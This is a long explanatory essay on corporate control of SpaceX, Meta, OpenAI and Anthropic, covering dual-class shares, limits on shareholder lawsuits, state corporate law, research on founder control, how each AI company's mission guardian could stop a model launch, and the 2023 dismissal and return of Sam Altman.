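Before the sale, the officials who oversee New York's state and city pension funds and CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, asked for one vote per share, a mostly independent board, and an end to Musk's protection from removal, according to Epstein in *Public Company, Private Control*. SpaceX went ahead with unequal votes and raised $85.7 billion. Some states also objected when index companies moved to add SpaceX quickly. Funds that track an index have to buy whatever is in it, even if they dislike the founder's terms.

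### Limits on what SpaceX's shareholders can sue over

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes sue. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf for harm they did to it, and any damages go to the company. SpaceX requires shareholders bringing such a suit to own at least 3% of its shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the prospectus price. Apart from Musk, the only owner above 3% in the prospectus's ownership table is a group of investment funds run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director.

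SpaceX also bars class actions, in which many investors sue together. If a misleading statement cost 100,000 investors $2,000 each, their combined losses of $200 million would be enough to pay for a serious case. But an investor suing alone would spend more on lawyers than the $2,000 claim is worth.

Under SpaceX's bylaws, disputes go to a Texas business court without a jury. If another court refuses to send a case there, the dispute normally goes to private arbitration. If more than three people bring similar claims to arbitration within three years, the later claims must wait until the first is finished.

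Some of these limits on shareholder suits may not survive in court. Federal law gives federal courts sole authority over many securities claims, and SpaceX acknowledges that its view that a state court can hear them is untested. Lawyers expect challenges, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, and some think the ban on class actions could leave the company facing an unmanageable number of separate arbitrations. The ownership threshold looks safer for now, since a federal district court has upheld a similar one at another Texas company.

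Even putting a question to a vote is difficult for SpaceX shareholders. The prospectus gives the ownership requirement as 3% of the voting shares in one part and as $1 million or 3% in another. Under either version, the shareholder must ask for support from the owners of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk together has less than 18%, so no one else can make a proposal on most subjects without first asking Musk to vote for it.

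### Choosing the state that writes the rules

The state where a company is incorporated supplies most of the law on what its directors owe shareholders, and a company can reincorporate in another state. The board proposes the move and the shareholders approve it, so a founder with most of the votes can usually arrange it. This gives the founder some choice over the law that is supposed to limit the founder's power.

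The case that led Musk to leave Delaware concerned Tesla, which has only one class of shares. In 2018 Tesla's board granted him a pay package worth up to $55.8 billion if the company met a series of targets. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued. In January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the package. It found that Musk had effectively controlled the deal with about 22% of the votes, that the directors who negotiated it were too close to him, and that Tesla had not fully informed shareholders before they approved it.

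Tesla's shareholders approved the same package again that June, along with a move to Texas, but the judge still refused to restore the pay. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored it, ruling that cancellation was too extreme because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work. The court awarded one dollar in damages and did not settle whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties.

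Tornetta, who owned nine shares, held up Musk's enormous payment for nearly two years, but the court eventually let Musk keep it. A shareholder that small could not start such a case at Tesla today, because the company has since adopted Texas's 3% ownership threshold, and meeting it would take tens of billions of dollars in shares.

Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025. Before that, a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder was fully protected from challenge only if independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had both approved it. For most deals, either approval is now enough. The law also says that someone with less than a third of the votes is not a controlling shareholder, so Musk would not have counted as one at Tesla in 2018.

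Renta blames threats by Musk and Zuckerberg to take their companies elsewhere, and calls the result a race to the bottom among states. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from company registrations, so it had reason to take such threats seriously. But the old rules also had drawbacks. Renta notes that Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, needed a full trial, an appeal and more than five years to win a lawsuit over Oracle's purchase of a company in which he owned a large stake.

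The amendment helps founders like Zuckerberg more than is obvious from its wording, because he elects the directors who would sit on a committee reviewing a deal between him and Meta. If they approve the deal, Meta does not need to ask the other shareholders to approve it.

Nevada and Texas protect directors further. Under Nevada law, shareholders generally cannot win damages from a director without proving fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Texas now applies a similar standard to its listed companies. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has moved to Nevada and urged other technology companies to follow, according to Renta. Despite Zuckerberg's reported threats to leave, Meta is still a Delaware company.

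A possible merger of SpaceX and Tesla may test these protections. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that in October 2026, after Musk called a merger a good idea, SpaceX formed a special committee to consider one, and Tesla formed its own to look at closer ties. Musk runs both companies but owns much more of SpaceX, so he could gain from a price that favoured it. Texas lets a company ask a court at the start to confirm that its committee is independent. Tesla's shareholders could still challenge the deal afterwards, but they would need 3% of the shares to bring a derivative suit and have to prove something close to fraud.

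### Whether founder control pays

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue that founders have a legitimate reason to want control. A founder may see value in a plan that others won't recognize until it works. If investors could replace the founder after two bad years, the plan would never get a chance. Investors may willingly accept fewer votes in exchange for a share of the returns. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, cites Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders as people who used such control to make decade-long bets that paid off.

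This defence covers the founder's freedom to choose a strategy but not to take the company's money, and Goshen and Hamdani want other shareholders to be protected against that. Musk's votes already protect his plans for SpaceX. Barring investors from suing together over a false statement doesn't protect those plans any further, although it may spare the company some worthless lawsuits.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that founder control may be useful at first but object to its lasting forever. They argue that a founder's special insight fades as the industry changes, while the founder's incentives often get worse. A founder who sells shares but keeps the votes bears less of the cost of a bad decision. Suppose a pet project would cost the company $1 billion and be worth $150 million to the founder personally. A founder with 30%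 of the shares would bear $300 million of that cost and drop the project, but one with 10% would bear only $100 million and go ahead.

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders agree to extend them. SpaceX's Class B shares have no such limit and can pass to Musk's family with their votes intact.

In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, up from about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among technology companies, it was 15 of 31. Anthropic's planned listing will also have more than one class, though it puts the controlling vote in a single share.

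Ritter also found that, since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), by the campaign group Open MIC, links founder control at social media companies to persistent financial underperformance. Ritter's averages give that claim little support, at least for young technology companies.

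The higher returns at founder-controlled companies do not show that founder control caused them. Founders can demand extra votes when many investors want to own their company, while founders of weaker companies have to accept what investors offer, so the founder-controlled companies may have been stronger to begin with. Returns can also fail to reflect a loss in value that investors expected when they bought. If a company would be worth $100 a share with equal votes and $90 with founder control, investors will pay $90 and earn a normal return, so the return data will not show the $10 loss.

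In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick avoided the second problem by studying what companies were worth instead of how their shares performed. They examined American companies with two classes of shares between 1995 and 2002, and found that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger share of the profits and less when insiders had a larger share of the votes. A founder with 60% of the votes and 13% of the profits therefore combines the two conditions associated with lower value.

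Cause and effect are uncertain here too. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of control by using characteristics that predict extra votes but should not affect value directly, such as whether a company's name included a person's name. The resulting estimates were about the same size as the earlier ones but less statistically certain.

A company's age explains some of the apparent conflict with Ritter's figures. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that companies with unequal votes tend to start out worth more than similar companies with equal votes, but that this advantage disappears roughly six to nine years after listing. Ritter's figures cover only three years and end before then. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2018), by Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely, found that older companies with unequal votes became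 less efficient than their peers.

On these averages, giving super-voting shares an expiry date looks better than allowing them permanently or banning them. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so both are well past the age at which the advantage usually fades. But both have been among the world's most successful companies since then, and an average is a poor guide to such large exceptions.

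### Profit for shareholders and safety for the public

All of these studies measure value to shareholders, so they cannot show whether founder control makes an AI company safer. A company could be worth more because it released a dangerous product early and left other people to bear the harm.

With super-voting shares, a founder can in principle hold back a risky AI model at a cost of $5 billion in profit without fearing a shareholder revolt, or release it without fearing the board. Open MIC argues that AI is too important for "founder kings" who answer to neither investors nor the public, but investors and the public may want different things.

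Without Zuckerberg's votes, Meta's other shareholders would have passed the proposals that gave them more power or information, but they would still have rejected the ones on AI data, chatbots, human rights and child safety, most of them by large margins. Some may have thought another report would be useless, so their votes don't prove they were indifferent to the harm. Still, if Zuckerberg had lost his extra votes, Meta would probably have listened more to its investors without becoming obviously more cautious.

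Super-voting shares also don't reliably predict what a founder thinks of regulation. Meta opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that was later vetoed, but Musk publicly supported it in August 2024, when he already controlled SpaceX and was building xAI to compete with the companies fighting the bill.

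## Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic on paper

A nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic choose directors and are charged with protecting each company's mission. Neither Sam Altman at OpenAI nor Dario Amodei at Anthropic can replace his company's whole board, whereas Mark Zuckerberg can replace Meta's. In November 2026, Anthropic's founders gained a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote through a single special share.

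### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. On October 28, 2025, it turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the right to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time.

The Foundation also received about 26% of OpenAI Group, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from special voting rights, not its stake, so it should still choose the whole board even if new shares cut its stake to 15%.

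The Foundation's directors choose their successors. When the conversion took effect, all but one of them, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. If the company's directors neglected the mission, most of the people responsible for replacing them would be those same directors. One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors know what the company is doing, while a separate board might hear only what managers chose to tell it.

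The safety committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than Delaware's usual rule for public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance the two. But the directors would usually be the first to decide whether a question concerns safety. Releasing a model that could help make a weapon clearly does, while cutting the testing budget to launch a month earlier could pass for an ordinary business decision.

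### What the attorneys general can enforce

OpenAI accepted these terms because it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the conversion. A charity has no shareholders who could sue if its directors misused its assets, so the states supervise charities on the public's behalf. Delaware had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California because it operates there. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection listing the terms, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

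The Delaware terms required at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to be off the company's board within a year. On a Foundation board of nine, seven directors could still sit on both boards. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

The attorneys general can investigate the Foundation and take it to court. If OpenAI stripped the safety committee of its power to halt releases, that would plainly break the terms, and a court could order OpenAI to restore the power. But if the committee discussed a worrying test result for an hour and approved the launch anyway, an attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the directors had breached their duties, which is much harder than showing that their judgement was bad. Neither office has the power to approve models before release.

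The agreements are still a binding constraint, because Altman and the other directors cannot cancel them on their own. They protect OpenAI's decision-making structure, but people inside the company still make the decisions. The constraint also depends on who holds office, since voters elect both attorneys general and a later one may enforce the terms less eagerly or agree to loosen them. One person told Fortune (2026) it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI asked for changes because its structure was making it hard to sell shares at a good price.

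OpenAI has not yet faced that problem. In September 2026, Altman said the company was delaying its share sale. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) connected the delay with concerns about AI safety. Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and pushed the sale to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, the best evidence on who controls it is the attorneys general's documents and the company's own descriptions.

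### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic went public first. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and it closed the sale the next day, having sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it sold another $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft and five chip companies. None of these buyers can outvote the founders.

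Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contained its preliminary prospectus, describes the company's five classes of common stock, each with a different combination of voting and profit rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
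| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |

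Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, Zinner reports from the final prospectus. Counting the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy would reduce both figures slightly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, says that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, so that limit presumably counts shares differently. Together, the two companies own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but neither has a vote on its directors.

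If Amazon sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain a vote. That dilutes the other Class A shareholders but not the founders, whose Class F share always has 50.1% of the vote. If there are 1,000 Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 1,004 votes. If conversions and new issues raise the number of Class A shares to 2,000, it carries about 2,008. A founder with ordinary super-voting shares would lose some control whenever the company issued more voting stock. The holders of the Class F share keep their 50.1% even if they sell every other share they own.

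### Seven founders with one share

The seven co-founders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president and board chair), and five others. Ben Mann is not one of the seven, though Anthropic has also described him as a co-founder. The company told Dina that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

Because a single company holds the Class F share, the founders have to settle any disagreement inside that company before it votes. If each founder had one vote there and the majority won, four people would control 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote, and the other three could not vote their part of it the other way. If Dario Amodei had the deciding say, the share would make him nearly as powerful on general matters as a single controlling founder. If the seven had to agree unanimously, any one of them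 could prevent the share from being used.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares the plan to Palantir's. Three Palantir founders have put their shares under a common agreement and generally vote as two of the three decide. This suggests that founders can keep control as a group even when one disagrees, though Anthropic's rule may differ.

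The founders' control is also supposed to end eventually. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, but that the Trust will run it once enough of them have left. Critics of super-voting shares have proposed expiry dates for them, but on this reading the founders' control has no such date, so the share could stay in force for 30 years if the founders stay that long.

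For now, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. The label is a little misleading, since the founders choose only three of the seven directors.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's one Class T share gives it the right to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, the plan was for it to choose one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Zinner reports that the Trust has had the right to elect four since February 2026.

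The Trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats on the seven-member board. That requirement could decide who controls the board, because three directors are not a majority and the fourth seat may stay empty if the trustees and the approver cannot agree on a candidate.

Jay Kreps, a director the Trust had elected, resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, so for more than four months the Trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

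The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and trustees have chosen their successors since then. Zinner explains that they do this by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, so a majority could refuse to renew a colleague who disagreed with them. Nobody outside the Trust appears to have an ordinary right to dismiss a trustee.

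The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so a profitable launch does not make them richer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the two most recent appointments were Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in July, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs in October. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. That might be enough to notice a conflict of interest or an executive who misleads the board. But trustees may depend heavily on the company's own experts to judge whether a model is dangerous. By contrast, an AI researcher chairs OpenAI's safety committee.

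### Who can switch off the Trust

Anthropic originally gave the Trust a termination clause. Large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called these provisions a failsafe because the Trust was an experiment that might go wrong.

An older version of the charter, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, allowed changes to the Trust's special shares in more than one way. One required 85% of the general vote, excluding the Trust's own shares. Another required, among other things, half of the earliest class of investors' shares and 75% of the votes of other investors holding voting preferred shares. Before a company lists, venture investors usually hold preferred shares, so the second method largely left the decision to investors.

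By October 2026 the charter contained no way for shareholders to override the Trust. According to loops, it allowed the Trust's share to become an ordinary share only if the trustees agreed. loops inferred that the termination clause had to be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the Trust had published. The charter also mentioned an unpublished voting agreement, which loops warned might limit which directors the Trust could elect.

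The November listing created another way to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can do so if the employees support them; neither group can do it alone. Employees other than the co-founders hold Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

Outside investors lost most of whatever power the old clause gave them. The Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so no resolution that needs more than half can pass without the founders. If the old 85% threshold still applied, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The investors would fall 35 points short even if they all voted together. They could end the Trust without the founders only if the trust agreement counted the investors'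 votes separately.

A supermajority of investors could have used the clause against a Trust that was destroying the company's value, or against one they merely considered too cautious. Now the people most likely to use it are managers whom the Trust is supposed to watch. The founders need the employees' support, and the employees may care about safety as much as the trustees do. But the employees also work for the founders, and many own shares that a successful launch would make more valuable. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's staff sided with him.

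Ordinary changes to the charter are harder for either side to force, because they normally need both board approval and a majority of the votes. If the Trust's four directors all agree, they can stop the founders from proposing a change, and the founders can vote down any change those directors propose. To give up Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, the founders would therefore need at least one director elected by the Trust to vote with them. A change that harmed the Trust's class of shares would normally also need the Trust's consent.

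### The same launch at each company

Suppose three days before a Friday launch, tests suggest that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The chief executive wants to release it anyway, and the mission guardian objects.

At OpenAI, the safety committee can halt a model's launch by itself, without dismissing anyone or showing that the model exceeds one of the company's thresholds. Neither Altman nor the company's board has the authority to overrule it.

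Altman's best remaining option would be to ask the Foundation's directors to replace the committee's members. A board can usually do that by majority vote, and most of the directors voting may also sit on the board of the company that wants to launch. If replacing the members counts as a significant change in governance, the attorneys general are entitled to advance notice, and one of them could ask a court to block it. Three days might not be long enough for any of this, and the launch stays on hold in the meantime, which favours the committee.

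The company's board, not the committee, can dismiss Altman, and if the board refuses, the Foundation can replace it. Microsoft and the other investors cannot appoint directors, so they can complain or threaten to withhold money but cannot vote the Foundation out.

At OpenAI, a launch is most likely to go ahead because the committee raises no objection. In 2025 the committee had four members, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. Those three might already have heard the case for a launch at a company board meeting, and would then have to consider the risk afresh.

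At Anthropic, the trustees have to work through the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the Trust can stop company decisions. According to loops, it presumably does this through the directors it elects. The trustees also need to find out about the launch in time. Before the listing, the charter entitled them to advance notice of certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but loops's examples don't include an ordinary product launch.

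If the trustees learned of the test result on Wednesday and asked their four directors to stop the launch, those directors could outvote the other three if all four agreed. They could also dismiss Amodei as chief executive. He would probably stay on the board, because the founders could keep electing him, but the founders could not elect enough directors to reinstate him, which leaves him considerably weaker than Zuckerberg in this respect.

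The four directors do not have to follow the trustees' wishes, because they owe their duties to Anthropic and its shareholders. If one of them thinks the launch is justified and votes with the founders' three directors, the launch goes ahead. The trustees could remove that director and elect another by Friday, unless the director holds the seat that needs additional approval. If a Trust seat is empty and the board splits three to three, Amodei would break the tie under a rule in the earlier charter, if the rule still applies and he has no conflict of interest.

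If the four directors stop the launch, the founders can try to persuade the employees to join them in overruling the Trust. They would have to do this fairly openly, because a company with thousands of employees could hardly keep such a vote secret. Neither the public shareholders nor Amazon nor Google could stop them by voting.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the launch | The Foundation's safety committee | A majority of the board |
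| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The board |
| Who can replace the directors | The Foundation, all of them | The Trust, four; the founders, three |
| Who chooses the guardian's members | The Foundation's own directors | The trustees |
| Who can overrule the guardian | Nobody inside the company; a court could order it to keep to its purpose | The founders together with the employees |
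| What outside investors can do by voting | They cannot elect a director | They cannot outvote the founders |

On paper, OpenAI's oversight body has more power over a release, and nobody inside the company can vote it out. Anthropic's is more independent of the company, since the trustees are not its directors and own none of its shares. OpenAI's safeguard would fail most easily if the same people approved a launch in both of their roles, and Anthropic's if one director changed sides, a seat were empty, or the founders won over the staff.

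### How the companies describe their accountability

When OpenAI announced the conversion, it said that the nonprofit "remains in control" of the company. That is legally accurate, since the Foundation appoints the company's whole board, but it leaves out that nearly all the nonprofit's directors were also directors of the company.

When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the Trust as independent of management and investors and as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The Trust is financially independent, and its power to elect four directors is real. But the description is less accurate after the listing, because management can now take part in overruling the Trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that buying shares gives the public no ordinary control over the company.

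Anthropic is more candid in its S-1 than in its announcements. It calls its structure "novel" and states on the cover that the founders will have 50.1% of the vote. It also includes a set of warnings about risks from its own governance. Because the S-1 is a legal document, it is the better guide where the two differ.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in the filing that it would host outside evaluators but would need the rest of the industry to join before it did much else to slow down. It also said it would fall behind its rivals unless it managed to use its models to build better ones. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in the filing. Since a prospectus is partly an attempt to sell shares, Anthropic may have written what it thought investors wanted to hear. But the board would have to explain itself to the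 same investors if it delayed an important model.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes further than Delaware law, which requires a report to shareholders every two years. Anthropic has promised a public one every year. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Anthropic measures itself against five goals, including making AI safety a universal practice backed by law. The Trust adds a commentary at the end, which gives the trustees a public place to object, but the company chose the goals and wrote the assessment.

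The listing did improve accountability in one way, by making it easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors over how they balance profit and the public benefit. In May 2026, when a funding round valued the company at $965 billion, shareholders needed about $19 billion in shares to sue. Now a group with $2 million in shares can, though such a lawsuit would still be hard to win.

### Protection from investors

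The best argument for both designs is that investors in an AI company profit from a launch but bear little of the harm if it goes wrong. Someone who owns 0.001% of Anthropic receives that fraction of the profits from a dangerous model, but a biological attack carried out with the model's help would mainly harm people who own no shares. A board that answered only to shareholders would feel pressure to release the model, especially if a competitor had just released a similar one. OpenAI and Anthropic let people without that financial interest choose directors, which makes it possible for a board to refuse to release it.

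The founders' share may strengthen this protection. Without it, investors who lost patience with Anthropic could elect three hostile directors and campaign to end the Trust. They now need the founders' support to do either. If both the founders and the trustees care about safety, each group can defend the other against pressure from the stock market.

The voting rules do not free Anthropic from financial pressure. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. In figures published for investors, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized. It can afford a delay because revenue is growing quickly and it expects to net about $117 billion from the share sale, but with commitments this large, it still needs its next model to sell.

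Investors without votes can also put pressure on Anthropic through contracts. Rijo reports that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If a delayed launch then caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose some of that funding whether or not Google had a board seat. Zinner rightly cautions that having such rights does not mean any supplier has used them to influence Anthropic.

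### Guardians who answer to no one

One objection to these designs is that the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the public cannot vote them out. If one of them became lazy, grew too close to the chief executive, or blocked a useful model for a foolish reason, nobody could easily correct the problem. Two attorneys general can at least take the OpenAI Foundation to court. Anthropic was never a charity, so it has no comparable agreement with a state.

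A termination clause is one answer to this problem. According to a paper discussed in Fortune, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's. The main difference between them in June 2026, before Anthropic's founders had their special share, was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust's role. Investors might have done so for bad reasons, but they would have been outsiders judging both the managers and the trustees. An override held by the founders and employees protects the company from an incompetent guardian, but insiders can also use it to get rid of a competent one.

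Anthropic's seven founders cannot be outvoted on general matters either, because they hold 50.1% of the vote. They have no duty to win anyone else's support, and their judgement may get worse with age, wealth or success. Anthropic's design is less extreme than SpaceX's, where only Elon Musk can remove himself, because the Trust directors could dismiss Amodei if they were united. But nobody outside Anthropic has a vote that could decide a dispute between the founders and the Trust.

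Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's Trust is publicly known to have halted a release over the chief executive's objection, which also makes their power hard to judge. The committee and the Trust may have settled disagreements with executives privately, or may never have seriously disagreed with them. Executives may also have avoided proposals they expected to be rejected.

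## What happened when overseers tried to use their powers

Four disputes show what can happen when an overseer challenges the people who run a company. They took place at OpenAI under its earlier structure, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Meta.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive at any time. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, conclude that these directors appear to have been obliged only to carry out the nonprofit's mission of building safe AI that benefits everyone. OpenAI had told its investors in writing that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft owned 49% of the company and had committed up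 to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board.

The board had six members. Altman was one, and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, was the chair. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

At noon on Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and they made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, who was not on the call, quit the same day. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

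Over the weekend, investors led by Thrive Capital campaigned for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the board to take him back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. For a while, the directors also had another option, a possible merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about it (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*).

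On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, by Fried and Reiter's count, signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

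On Wednesday, November 22, the board gave in. Altman came back as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo left, and two new directors joined the board. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman returned to the board the following March.

### What the directors said they were not told

Much of the evidence about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. He sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming they had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

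Toner testified at the trial that she learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter screenshots, Lopatto (2026) reports in The Verge. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. McCauley said in a video deposition that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reports. She also described resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers.

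Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with them. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had a strong reason to help his case. Toner and McCauley had no such tie to Musk, though they were also defending their own decision to dismiss Altman.

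In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever confirms that he sent a 52-page memo of his concerns only to the independent directors. The employees who had to choose a side saw a brief public statement that gave no examples. According to Courthouse News, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get clear answers from the board either, and called the affair "amateur city". The directors may have had good reasons to protect their sources, but their silence made it easy for employees to believe that the board had no case.

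Altman gave a different account on May 12, 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and that he blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said (*Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony*, 2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed four former colleagues who had testified that Altman had lied to or misled them (Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley), and Altman disagreed with all of them.

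The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the dismissal, also concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and that concerns about product safety had not driven the decision. The dismissal is still relevant to safety, because a board can't judge whether a product is safe if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it.

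### Why the employees could overrule the board

OpenAI's directors could dismiss anyone at the company but could not stop employees from leaving. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, calls people in the employees' position "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers whom a company cannot do without and who also own a share of its future profits.

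OpenAI's employees stood to lose a lot of money. Outside investors were pulling out of a deal to buy employees' shares and considered valuing those shares at zero. After Altman returned, Thrive went ahead with a purchase in February 2024 that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. If the number of shares had stayed the same, a $1 million stake would have grown to about $2.8 million.

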